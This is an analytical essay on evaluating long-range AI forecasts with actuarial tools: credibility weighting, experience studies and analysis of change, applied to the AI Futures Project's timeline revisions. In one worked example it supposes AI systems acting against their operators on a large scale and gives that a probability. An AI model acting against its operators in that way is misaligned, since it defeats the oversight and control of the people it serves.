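The researchers applied ten such checks to about a dozen forecasting systems built from eight language models. On questions from forecasting platforms, smaller violations of a rule about conditional probabilities went with better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92, but this was the highest of 40 correlations. For the rule that the two chances must add up to one, the correlation was at least 0.60 on those questions but negative on questions made from news articles. Stronger models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate, so part of the relationship may reflect general ability.

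A forecaster can also pass several of the consistency checks without any skill, by giving 50% to everything. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a system's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the targeted checks but not reliably more accurate.

Unlike short-run questions, consistency checks apply directly to the long-run forecasts we care about. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of AGI by 2040, a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Together these imply about a 14% chance of catastrophe. If the same forecaster says 5% when asked directly, the evaluator can tell today that at least one of the four numbers is wrong. Even if the numbers were consistent, all four could still be wrong. The checks add no outcomes, so they don't increase the effective number of trials. Paleka and colleagues released a set of 900 questions,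 with 3,000 checks, that is due to resolve in 2028. Researchers can then start to test whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will forecast. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the other group to aim for accuracy, the best guess about its answer is the most accurate answer one can find. The organisers can pay forecasters immediately, even on a question about 2100.

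Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using questions with known resolutions. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to an ordinary proper score. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. So the method can make people work as hard as an ordinary proper score does, at least on questions whose outcomes can be checked.

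Reciprocal scoring can't reveal an error that both groups share. If the right probability of some event is 20% and both groups say 2%, everybody gets a perfect reciprocal score. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that forecasters have no easier way to guess what the others will say. They doubt both assumptions for AI catastrophe, because there is little evidence for extra effort to uncover and because a large 2022 tournament published median forecasts that later participants could copy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, present such methods as a supplement to accuracy scores. They argue that the method would be worth using even if its benefits were modest and limited to the next one to five years.

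A reciprocal score is therefore evidence of effort and of knowing what other experts think. Counting it as a trial would be a mistake.

### The reference-class objection

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no method of this sort will help with forecasts of the probability that AI causes human extinction. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use a reference class, a set of similar past cases, as an insurer does with the accidents of drivers in the same city. Extinction caused by AI has no such class. Researchers have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but we can't learn from these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to use a theory, and nobody has one for AI comparable to what astronomers have for huge asteroids. Astronomers can estimate that risk without having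 seen a huge asteroid hit, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. The third is to rely on the forecaster's judgement, but judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The highest quarter of the experts' estimates were at least a hundred times the lowest quarter of the superforecasters'.

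A track record would normally help us choose between them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, however, that skill at predicting elections is no reason to trust someone's forecast of an alien landing, and that exaggerating small risks barely changes a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the right probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, and in each set the right probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better log score.

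That number is so large almost entirely because the two forecasters get different questions. If both answer the same ones, their scores differ only where the right probability is below 1%, and about 100,000 questions are enough. If the evaluator asks only about such rare events, about 1,000 are enough. With ε as the floor of 0.01, the better forecaster's lead in log score on these questions has a mean and a variance of about ε/4 each, so the number required is 1.645² × (ε/4)/(ε/4)², or about 1,080. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the chance of that under the forecast was only 5%. With several hundred independent rare events, an evaluator can therefore catch people who inflate small risks in general. But those events would be things like bank failures and epidemics, and forecasters who do well on them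 might not do well on AI.

A better reply starts from what Narayanan and Kapoor concede. They say the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, largely agree that a unique event can have a probability in principle, and accept that past skill at forecasting AI milestones is evidence of future skill. A forecast of catastrophe depends partly on such milestones. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to AI that can do most human work by 2040, 30% to such systems acting against their operators on a large scale if they are built, and 5% to extinction if they do so. The product is 0.9%. An evaluator can score the forecaster's record on capability milestones long before 2040, and tests of existing systems provide some evidence about the second number. If someone's forecasts of the early steps keep failing, their forecast of catastrophe deserves less trust.

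This reply doesn't cover the last step. Suppose years of testing confirm the 60% and narrow the second number to between 20% and 40%, while informed people still put the third anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. The product then ranges from 0.012% to 4.8%, a factor of 400, of which the untested step contributes a factor of 200. Scoring the milestones can show that a forecaster has misjudged the pace of AI, but not whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is nearer the truth.

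Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments should reject restrictions on AI development that rest on such numbers. Unreliability alone doesn't support this, because nobody can validate low estimates any more than high ones. They answer that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has the burden of proof, which is a view about government that no score could settle. An evaluator can still record a probability of AI catastrophe, check it against the forecaster's other numbers and score the steps that resolve, but should mark the probability itself as unvalidated.

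## How actuaries separate experience from changed assumptions

Narayanan and Kapoor use car insurers as their example of forecasters who can justify a probability, because they have observed many similar drivers. Life insurers and pension funds also have data on many similar people. Their forecasts run for decades, but some of their members die every year. These deaths give their actuaries, who calculate what the organisations will have to pay, regular evidence on whether the assumed death rates are right. The procedure for using that evidence is called an experience study.

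### An experience study step by step

The actuary first measures exposure, the total time during which the study would have counted people's deaths. *Experience Study Calculations* (Atkinson and McGarry, 2016), a manual for the Society of Actuaries, counts someone who stays in the study all year as one life-year and someone who leaves after 110 days as 0.30. Someone who dies during the year counts as a full life-year, so that the death rate can't exceed one and doesn't depend on when in the year people died.

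Actuaries calculate expected deaths by multiplying the exposure by the assumed death rate. If 10,000 people are exposed for a year at an assumed rate of 0.5%, the actuary expects 50 deaths. If 60 people die, the actual-to-expected ratio (A/E) is 60/50, or 120%.

Next, the actuary compares the excess with random variation. When deaths are rare and independent, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard deviation is √50, or 7.1, so the ten extra deaths put the total 1.4 standard deviations above the expected number. If the assumed 0.5% death rate was right, 60 or more people would still die in about one year in eleven. With 100,000 people, 500 expected deaths and 600 actual deaths, the A/E would also be 120%, but the excess would be 4.5 standard deviations, and luck would be a very poor explanation.

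A ratio of actual to expected deaths (A/E) near 100% can hide errors that cancel, with too many deaths in one group and too few in another, so actuaries also calculate it for subgroups such as smokers or holders of large policies. According to Insurance Portal, the Canadian Institute of Actuaries' 75th annual study of this kind found that the A/E falls as policies get larger, and that published mortality tables don't yet reflect this. A pattern that recurs across studies is more likely to come from a wrong assumption than from luck.

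In one of the manual's examples, a standard table implied 49 deaths among female pensioners aged 65 to 69, with 3,890 life-years of exposure, but 36 occurred, for an A/E of 73.5%. Atkinson and McGarry comment that 73% of the table may be a reasonable best estimate for projections. But the shortfall is only 1.9 standard deviations, and a correct table would produce 36 or fewer deaths about 3% of the time. An actuary could fairly suspect that the table is too high for these women, but would find it much harder to estimate by how much.

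### How far to move the assumption

Most actuaries choose something between keeping the old rate until the evidence against it is overwhelming and adopting each new result in full. IMRF, a public pension fund in Illinois, usually sets new assumptions between the old ones and the recent experience, and rarely adopts the experience in full. The Wisconsin Retirement System (2024) must study its assumptions in depth every three years, and adjusts them for basic trends but not for random yearly fluctuations.

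Credibility theory provides a formula for the compromise. Let Z be the credibility, a weight from 0 to 1. Then

new rate = Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × old rate.

The classical method, called limited fluctuation, chooses Z so that luck can't move the new rate very much. According to O'Reilly's *Limited fluctuation credibility theory*, a textbook chapter, the original paper was Mowbray's of 1914, and the idea came from insurance for injured workers. The usual standard gives experience full weight if there is a 90% chance that random variation will keep it within 5% of its expected value. With n claims, the standard deviation is 1/√n of the expected number, and 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The standard therefore requires 1.645/√n to be no more than 0.05, so

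n = (1.645/0.05)² = 1,082 claims.

With fewer claims, the actuary reduces the weight, Z, until the fluctuation fits within the same 5%. Multiplying the observed rate by Z also multiplies its random variation by Z, so Z × 1.645/√n must equal 0.05, which gives Z = √(n/1,082). For 60 claims, Z is 0.24, and the assumed death rate rises from 0.500% to 0.524%. For the manual's pensioners, Z is 0.18, and the assumption moves to 95% of the table, well above the observed 73%.

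Most of the Canadian life insurers in a 2019 Society of Actuaries survey used this method. It is simple, but it ignores how good the old assumption was, giving a rate based on millions of similar people the same weight as a guess.

Hans Bühlmann's alternative takes this into account. Its weight is

Z = n/(n + k),

where n is the amount of experience. As OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* explains, the actuary needs to know how much losses vary by chance for a single risk and how much the expected losses differ between risks. The constant k is the first variance divided by the second. It is also the amount of experience at which the new data and the old assumption get equal weight, since Z is one half when n = k.

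For death rates, we can measure n in expected deaths. If the true rates of similar pools typically differ from the table by a fraction d, then k is about 1/d².

| Typical difference between pools | k | Weight with 50 expected deaths | New assumed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 0.11 | 0.511% |
| 10% | 100 | 0.33 | 0.533% |
| 20% | 25 | 0.67 | 0.567% |

The actuary should give the 60 deaths more weight the more pools differ in their underlying death rates, because an unusual year is probably luck if pools hardly differ. The classical weight of 0.24 is right if these rates typically differ by about 8%, which users of the classical method assume without stating it. An insurer with hundreds of pools can estimate the difference from its own data.

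Actuaries can override whichever formula they use. The Actuaries Institute's *Framework for Setting Life Insurance Best Estimate Assumptions* (2024), an Australian guide, says that past experience is not always a good indicator of the future, for example if the insurer has changed its rules for accepting claims. It also cautions that the last period of a study may be missing many claims that nobody has reported yet. Counts of AI incidents have the same problem. The guide advises actuaries to record each material judgement, the reason for it and how sensitive the result is to it.

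### The analysis of change

An insurer that raises its assumed death rate has to explain what the change did to its accounts. It does this with an analysis of change, which goes from the old valuation to the new one in fixed steps and recalculates the total after each.

Suppose the 10,000 people in the earlier example each hold a life insurance policy with ten years left, and nobody cancels. The insurer wants to know how many death claims are still to come.

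| Step | Expected future claims | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's valuation, ten years left | 488.9 | |
| Move forward one year on the old assumptions | 438.9 | −50.0 |
| Replace the 50 expected deaths with the 60 actual ones | 438.5 | −0.4 |
| Raise the assumed rate from 0.500% to 0.524% | 459.1 | +20.6 |

The whole increase in expected future claims, from 438.9 to 459.1, comes from the actuary's decision to give the extra deaths a weight of 0.24. With a weight of 0 there would have been no increase, and with a weight of 1 it would have been about 86 claims. The deaths themselves led to ten unexpected claims during the year, but they slightly reduced future claims because fewer people are left to die.

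Reversing the last two steps would change each figure by only about 0.02. The order can matter much more when one change alters the effect of another, so the insurer should use the same order every year.

The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 19 Employee Benefits* (IAS 19) similarly divides an employer's actuarial gains and losses on a pension plan into experience adjustments and the effects of changes in actuarial assumptions. The employer records an experience adjustment if more pensioners died last year than it assumed, and a change in assumptions if it now expects more deaths in future years. If the employer changes the pensions it has promised, it records the effect separately, as past service cost. An evaluator should likewise distinguish a change in the question from a change in the forecast.

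An experience adjustment is the pension version of the experience variance, and IAS 19 doesn't require the employer to separate luck from error within it. The standard requires separate lines for changes in demographic and financial assumptions but not for experience, although companies commonly add one. American public pension plans publish a similar schedule. In one for a North Carolina plan with 1,457 members, MyNCRetirement (2023) lists $29.9 million for differences between expected and actual experience and $2.2 million for changes in benefits.

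The United States publishes a much larger analysis of change for Social Security, its public pension and disability system. Its main measure is the actuarial balance, roughly the system's income minus its costs over the next 75 years, as a percentage of the wages it taxes. In the Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), the balance fell from −3.82% to −4.42%. *Disaggregation of Changes in the Long-Range Actuarial Balance* (Chu and Burkhalter, 2026) adds up the same categories of change for every report since 1983.

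| Cause | Change in 2026 report (percentage points) | Total since 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | −0.16 | −0.26 |
| Valuation period | −0.07 | −2.51 |
| Demographic data and assumptions | −0.44 | −0.51 |
| Economic data and assumptions | +0.10 | −0.90 |
| Disability data and assumptions | +0.02 | −0.31 |
| Methods and programme data | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Total | −0.60 | −4.44 |

More than half of the decline in Social Security's actuarial balance since 1983 comes from the yearly shift in the valuation period. Each year the 75-year window drops a past year and adds a distant one with a large deficit, so the balance would have fallen even if every assumption had been correct. Similarly, a forecaster's probability that some AI event will happen "within ten years" can change from one year to the next just because the ten-year window has moved.

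Three of these categories mix new data with changed assumptions, but the report's text gives enough detail to separate most of the demographic part. The Trustees lowered their assumed birth rate for 2050 onwards from 1.90 to 1.75 children per woman, which reduced the balance by 0.33 points. Changed assumptions about immigration and emigration reduced it by another 0.17 points. Updates to recent data raised the balance by about 0.06 points in total, mainly because death rates were higher than projected. That total includes a reduction of only 0.02 points from fewer births than expected in 2024 and 2025.

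The lower-than-expected birth figures directly reduced the balance by 0.02 points, and the Trustees' decision about what low birth rates mean for the long run reduced it by another 0.33. The Trustees had to weigh evidence that family life has changed permanently against evidence that women are having children later. A reader who saw only the −0.44 couldn't tell how much of it depended on that judgement.

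### Mortality level and mortality trend

An actuary can estimate the current death rate from a large pool of people because one person's death usually has little to do with another's. The trend, or how fast the rate is falling from year to year, is much harder to estimate because each year adds only one new value, however many people the insurer covers, and a flu epidemic or a medical advance can affect everyone's risk at once.

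Suppose a common shock typically moves everyone's death rate by 5% in a given year. If E is the number of expected deaths, the variance of the ratio of actual to expected deaths (A/E) is then 1/E + 0.05².

| People | Expected deaths | Standard deviation of A/E, independent deaths | With a 5% common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 14.1% | 15.0% |
| 1 million | 5,000 | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| 100 million | 500,000 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

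The common shock hardly matters for the small pool, but it causes almost all the variation in the large ones, and adding people doesn't reduce it. The effective number of trials in one year of experience is therefore at most 1/0.05², or 400 independent deaths, so no pool could meet the classical standard of 1,082 claims in a single year.

The limit matters even more for the trend. If an insurer assumes that death rates fall by 1% a year and the right figure is 1.5%, the death rate after 30 years will be 14% lower than assumed, which is expensive for pension providers. If common shocks move the yearly change by about two percentage points and each year's shock is independent, the average over N years has a standard error of 2/√N percentage points. The half-point error would then take 64 years to reach two standard errors.

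COVID-19 was a common shock of this kind. If an epidemic raises deaths by 15% in a pool where 5,000 were expected, there are 750 more deaths than expected, a difference of more than ten Poisson standard deviations. A test that treats the deaths as independent would almost certainly reject the assumed death rate, even though that rate may have been accurate for a normal year.

The Social Security Administration excludes data for 2020 to 2023 when it calculates starting death rates and their rate of improvement, to avoid biasing its projections. The Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2023) left its projection model unchanged and let users add their own estimates of the pandemic's effect for each year to 2027 and for the period after that. Both approaches rely on judgement about how long the effect will last. Removing the bad years also makes the past look smoother than it was, so a forecaster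 who estimates uncertainty from the remaining years will make the range too narrow. The Australian guide mentions both removing events that won't recur and allowing for extreme outcomes that the sample may not represent well enough.

### How actuaries set the trend

Actuaries combine extrapolation with judgement because the data can't determine the trend. Armstrong, Falkous and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *Evaluating Biometric Trend Drivers*, and their company, the reinsurer RGA, broadly follows it. The actuary sets a short-term rate of improvement close to the recent one, a long-term rate based partly on expert opinion, and a convergence period over which the short-term rate moves to the long-term rate. The paper calls the long-term rate and the convergence period highly subjective.

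The actuary then considers drivers, which are specific causes that could move mortality off the extrapolated path, such as anti-obesity drugs or better tests for cancer. Armstrong and colleagues rank these by how large the effect would be, how soon it would come and how likely it is. They begin with a rough calculation and stop if the effect is small. Suppose 30% of people are eligible for a new drug, 40% of those take it and it reduces their death rate by 10%. Total deaths would then fall by 1.2%.

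Simply adding the 1.2% to the projection would be a mistake, because the past trend already includes the effect of earlier drugs, and extrapolating it assumes that something will keep producing similar gains. Death rates from many cancers have fallen steadily for years, so a new cancer treatment may only produce gains that the projection already includes. An effective treatment for dementia would be a clearer departure from the trend, because there has been little progress to extrapolate. Two actuaries can therefore agree about a drug's effect but disagree about whether to change the assumption.

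Armstrong and colleagues recommend adjusting for only a few drivers. A long list would be hard to keep up to date and would give a false impression of precision. They also want actuaries to document the drivers they investigated and dropped, so that a colleague can see why a well-publicised breakthrough had no effect on the assumption.

### AI progress resembles the trend

Testing an AI model on more tasks is like adding people to a mortality study. When METR tests a model on 228 tasks, the results on different tasks are partly independent, so adding tasks improves the estimate of that model's time horizon.

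Long-run forecasts depend mainly on the growth rate, and the comparison with an insurance pool fails for that rate. METR may measure five models in 2026 or fifty, but either way it observes only one year of progress at the frontier. A forecaster whose milestones have an actual-to-expected (A/E) ratio of 150% may have made one error about the growth rate and repeated it in every forecast.

AI forecasters may be in a worse position than this analogy suggests. Actuaries have many decades of death rates, whereas METR's series begins in 2019. Lower mortality also does little to speed up medical research, but AI can speed up AI research, so the growth rate could change for reasons that the past data barely show.

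Bühlmann's formula still helps, because it makes the forecaster's judgement explicit. It gives new experience a weight of n/(n + k), where n is the number of years of experience and k is the variance due to chance divided by the variance of the forecaster's uncertainty about the lasting rate. Suppose a forecaster assumed that the time horizon would double twice a year, but it doubled four times a year on average over the last two years. These are round numbers, close to METR's long-run and recent rates. Suppose also that chance moves the yearly figure by about one doubling. If the forecaster thought the lasting rate could easily be one doubling higher or lower than assumed, k is 1, the new experience gets a weight of two thirds, and the assumption rises to 3.3 doublings a year. If the forecaster was sure of the assumed rate to within half a doubling, k is 4, the weight is one third, and the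 assumption rises to 2.7.

Under these two assumptions, the five doublings from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to a month of work would take 1.5 and 1.9 years. An insurer would estimate k from its other pools, but AI forecasters have no set of comparable histories, so k is itself an assumption. Two reasonable forecasters can therefore react differently to the same two years. If they record k beforehand, an evaluator can at least check whether a later revision matches what their stated uncertainty implied.

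Forecasters, like actuaries, need to avoid adding the effect of a driver that the trend already includes. METR found that AI development at Anthropic had reached nearly twice its earlier pace, but this may not justify halving the assumed doubling time. Each doubling may well take more research than the one before. If so, some of the extra speed is needed just to keep the trend going, as new cancer treatments are needed to sustain the trend in a mortality projection. A forecaster who adjusts for the speedup should therefore state how much of it the trend already included.

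## Breaking down a change in an AI timeline forecast

The date in an AI forecast can change for several reasons at once. Suppose a forecaster's median date for a milestone was April 2029 a year ago and is August 2029 now. Progress may have been slower than the forecaster expected, or it may have been faster but the forecaster now thinks the milestone requires more. To find out, an evaluator can adapt the analysis of change that actuaries use to explain why an insurer's total moved, making one change to the forecaster's model at a time and recording the forecast date after each.

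### The procedure

The evaluator starts with the archived model and its old date, then takes these steps in order:

1. Rerun the old model with the new data, using the old version of the test and all the old assumptions. The resulting change in the date is the experience variance.
2. Correct errors, such as a programming bug or a mistyped input. These aren't assumptions, because the forecaster never chose them.
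3. Restate the measurements, replacing past values as well as recent ones if the test or the method has changed.
4. Change the parameters, such as the growth rate or the capability level that the milestone requires.
5. Change the model's structure, for example by adding the effect of AI on AI research.
6. Change the definition of the milestone. The date after this step answers a different question, so nobody should compare it directly with the old one.

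If the forecaster also adjusts the model's output by judgement, any change in that adjustment gets its own line at the end.

Anyone with the archived model and data can repeat the first three steps and should get nearly the same dates. The later steps depend on what the forecaster now believes, so an outsider can repeat them only if the forecaster has published the new values.

### An invented example

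At the start of 2025, a forecaster wants to predict when AI will be able to replace a programmer. The forecaster assumes that this requires a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, or a month of work. The best model has a horizon of one hour, and the forecaster assumes that horizons double every seven months. Then

months remaining = D × log₂(R/h),

where D is the doubling time in months, R is the required horizon and h is the current one. Going from 1 hour to 167 takes 7.38 doublings, or 51.7 months.

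A year later, 39.7 months should remain and the horizon should be 3.3 hours, but the horizon is actually 5 hours. The forecaster also shortens the assumed doubling time to five months and raises the requirement to 2,000 hours, or a year of work.

| Step | Months remaining | Change | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 51.7 | | April 2029 |
| Move forward one year | 39.7 | −12.0 | April 2029 |
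| Enter the new horizon of 5 hours | 35.4 | −4.3 | December 2028 |
| Shorten the doubling time to 5 months | 25.3 | −10.1 | February 2028 |
| Raise the requirement to 2,000 hours | 43.2 | +17.9 | August 2029 |

Faster-than-expected AI progress brought the forecast date forward by 4.3 months, but the forecaster's new view of what it takes to replace a programmer pushed it back by more than that, leaving a net delay of three and a half months. Someone who saw only the first and last dates might wrongly conclude that AI progress had been disappointing.

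Raising the requirement from 167 to 2,000 hours is an assumption change because the milestone is still "AI that can replace a programmer", and both figures are guesses about the time horizon needed for that. If the original question had been when the time horizon would reach 167 hours, then 2,000 hours would be a new question, and the forecaster's revised answer to the original would be February 2028.

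### The order of the steps

Raising the requirement from 167 to 2,000 hours adds 3.58 doublings. These take 17.9 months if each doubling takes five months, but 25.1 months if each takes seven. The breakdown therefore depends on whether the evaluator changes the requirement or the doubling time first.

| Change | Doubling time first | Requirement first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | −10.1 | −17.3 | −13.7 |
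| Requirement | +17.9 | +25.1 | +21.5 |
| Total | +7.8 | +7.8 | +7.8 |

The two orders differ by 7.2 months, which is the two months saved on each of the 3.58 extra doublings. That saving exists only because the forecaster made both changes, so there is no single correct way to divide it. Averaging over the two orders gives half of it to each change. Economists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint gain among partners. Five changes have 120 possible orders, but the evaluator needs to run the model only 32 times, once for each combination of old and new settings.

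The evaluator should still apply the new data first, because the experience variance compares the outcome with the *old* assumptions. If the evaluator shortened the doubling time first, the expected horizon after a year would be 5.3 hours. The actual 5 hours would then fall slightly short and move the forecast date 0.4 months later, even though it was well ahead of what the forecaster had expected. Averaging therefore makes sense only for the changes applied after the new data.

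In a model this simple, the order of the changes doesn't matter if each is expressed as a percentage. The new doubling time cuts the remaining time by 29% and the new requirement raises it by 71%, in either order. This works only because the remaining time is a doubling time multiplied by a number of doublings. It fails if the doublings get faster, as in the AI Futures Project's model. For such models, the evaluator should use the same order every time and also publish the average across orders when it differs much from that result.

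### How much of the revision the experience warrants

The forecaster shortened the doubling time from seven months to five after seeing one good year. Does one year justify that?

At the old rate, the horizon should have doubled 1.71 times during the year. It doubled 2.32 times, so the surprise was 0.61 doublings. Suppose that the noise in a year's progress and the forecaster's uncertainty about the old rate both have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings a year. The credibility of one year, its weight against the old assumption, is then one half, and the warranted rate is

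1.71 + ½ × 0.61 = 2.02 doublings a year,

or one doubling every 5.9 months. With that doubling time, 30.1 months remain. Of the 10.1 months that the forecaster took off by changing the growth rate, the year's experience warrants 5.3 and the other 4.8 need separate evidence.

No credibility weight could justify a doubling time of five months, or 2.4 doublings a year, because even a forecaster who ignored the old assumption and adopted the observed rate would get 5.2 months. The forecaster must therefore be relying on something else, such as results on other benchmarks or news of a better training method. These may be good reasons, and a five-month doubling time isn't implausible, since it is about 1.1 standard deviations from the warranted rate. But the forecaster should list these reasons separately so that an evaluator can check them later.

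If the forecaster had been sure of the old rate to within 0.25 doublings a year, the credibility would be 0.2 and the warranted doubling time 6.5 months.

Measurement noise also affects the starting point. If all the yearly noise comes from measurement, the measured 5 hours is probably too high, and the best estimate of the true horizon is about 4 hours. That leaves 31.9 months at the warranted rate instead of 30.1.

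Restating old measurements can remove much of the surprise. If a correction like the one METR made in March 2026 lowered the 5-hour value to 4 hours but left the starting value at one hour, the surprise would fall from 0.61 doublings to 0.29, a little less than half its original size, and the warranted doubling time would be 6.5 months. If the correction cut both values by 20%, the surprise would be unchanged, because the horizon would still have grown fivefold. The evaluator therefore has to restate the old measurements before deciding how much of the growth was real.

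### The AI Futures Project's medians

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts often and has usually given reasons. Its headline milestone has changed, but it has kept forecasting when AI will be able to match the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work, which it treats as AGI. These are Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's medians for AGI, with the reasons they gave.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Stated reasons |
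|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Lifland: two versions of the AI 2027 model gave earlier dates |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to the model, and "downlift" |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than in AI 2027. Lifland: first results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | New model |
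| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New ways to anchor the model |
| November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author | Same range | METR's report on Anthropic |

The April 2026 dates come from subtracting the shift of about one and a half years that the project announced. "Downlift" apparently refers to METR's 2025 experiment, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Lifland's forecast appears to move by half a year between November 2025 and January 2026, but this may be an artefact, because the AI Futures Project counts "2035" without a month as the middle of that year.

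Lifland had moved his forecast all the way from 2031 to 2035 before the project published its new model at the end of December. An evaluator who attributed the whole change to the December announcement would miss the model corrections that contributed to a two-year shift in July.

### December 2025

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes the project's most detailed numerical breakdown of a forecast change. The forecast is for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that far outperforms a leading AI company's human programmers. With Lifland's parameters set to their medians, the arrival date moved back about five years, from January 2027 in the AI 2027 model to December 2031 in the new one.

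| Stated reason | Label | Years added |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizons grew more slowly than expected | Experience variance, plus any change in the growth rate that followed | 0.6 |
| Other parameter estimates | Assumption change | 0.4 |
| Less help from AI before the milestone | Error correction and change of structure | 2 |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | Assumption change | 1 |
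| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | Change of structure | 1 |

Disappointing progress therefore explains at most 0.6 of the five years, and even that figure depends on the measure. The project used the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five, and noted that this ignored Claude Opus 4.5's strong result on the 50% horizon.

The two years from "less help from AI" have several causes. The old model didn't properly account for diminishing returns. If AI doubled the speed of research, the model permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency, as if further gains never got harder to find. The forecasters hadn't realised they were assuming this, so it makes sense to count the fix as an error correction, though another evaluator might call it a structural change. The old model also overestimated the speedup from AI systems between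 those of 2025 and the superhuman coder. Half of that excess came from a bug, and half from an optimistic method of filling in the intermediate values. The project didn't report how the two years divide between diminishing returns and the excess speedup, so the bug could account for anything from almost nothing to a year.

The total shift also depends on which version of the old model is the starting point. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took less effort than the last, and in the other, growth was exponential. The exponential version forecast a superhuman coder in September 2028, so starting from it would make the shift three and a quarter years. The project used the first version for the breakdown because it is closer to the new model.

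These figures also describe the model, not Lifland's own forecast. In April 2025 he put his median for the superhuman coder at 2030, later than the model's date, because he suspected that the model contained mistakes he didn't know about. It did, and because he had allowed for them, he had less to revise when they were found. In December he again adjusted the model's date for an automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff, from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes.

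Kokotajlo kept his model's median but widened the distribution, with a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of none by 2050. He also mentioned private information that pointed towards earlier dates, a reason that nobody outside the project can classify.

### April 2026

Three months later both men moved their dates earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The post lists four changes.

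| Stated reason | Label |
|---|---|
| Switch to version 1.1 of METR's time horizons | Restatement |
| Data on Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Experience variance |
| Current doubling time cut from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | Assumption change |
| Kokotajlo's required 80% time horizon cut from 3 years to 1 | Assumption change |

The project published no numbers for the separate effects, and the labels overlap. It gave three reasons for the shorter doubling time: METR's new version showed a faster trend than the old one, new models had stayed on the fast trend, and the forecasters had analysed the existing data further. The first reason is a restatement, so part of this assumption change follows from a restatement.

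The restatement may have mattered a lot. METR's larger task suite had reduced the measured doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The same proportional cut would shorten a doubling time of 5.5 months to 4.5, which is Lifland's new figure and two-thirds of the way to Kokotajlo's. The match could be a coincidence, since both men were estimating the present doubling time from several kinds of evidence. Still, before accepting the project's summary that agentic coding had progressed faster than it expected, an evaluator would want to see a run that uses the old models' restated horizons and leaves out the new models.

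If we assume steady exponential growth, we can estimate how much the changed assumptions moved each forecast, because the remaining time is proportional to the doubling time. Kokotajlo had almost four years left in January, so cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 shortens his forecast by about a year. Reducing the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. Together these changes account for his whole shift, leaving none to attribute to the new models or the restatement. Lifland had six years left, so his cut to 4.5 months shortens his forecast by a little over a year, and everything else accounts for the remaining half year or so of his shift.

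But steady growth is a poor guide to this model. In December Kokotajlo replaced his usual accelerating growth with exponential growth, kept his other parameters the same, and the date for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, the date moved back four years, to 2030. In April he made a similar cut to the doubling time in the accelerating version, and all his changes together moved the date by only about a year and a half. An outsider without the model runs could easily misjudge how much each change contributed.

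Kokotajlo said he lowered his requirement because Opus 4.6 was impressive. He was reacting to experience, but a credibility formula can't check the change because Opus 4.6's results don't measure how long a horizon an automated coder needs. The change reflects his judgement about what the horizon scale means. The post also cites Anthropic's revenue growth, a comparison of events with AI 2027 and the continued confidence of some company researchers, but again gives no separate effect on the dates for any of them.

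### August 2026

The project's August revision hardly changed the dates but changed much of the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They therefore added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers.

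The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. That gives

5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21 months,

or about May 2028, very close to his April median. He found it striking that the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him almost the same date, and became slightly more confident as a result.

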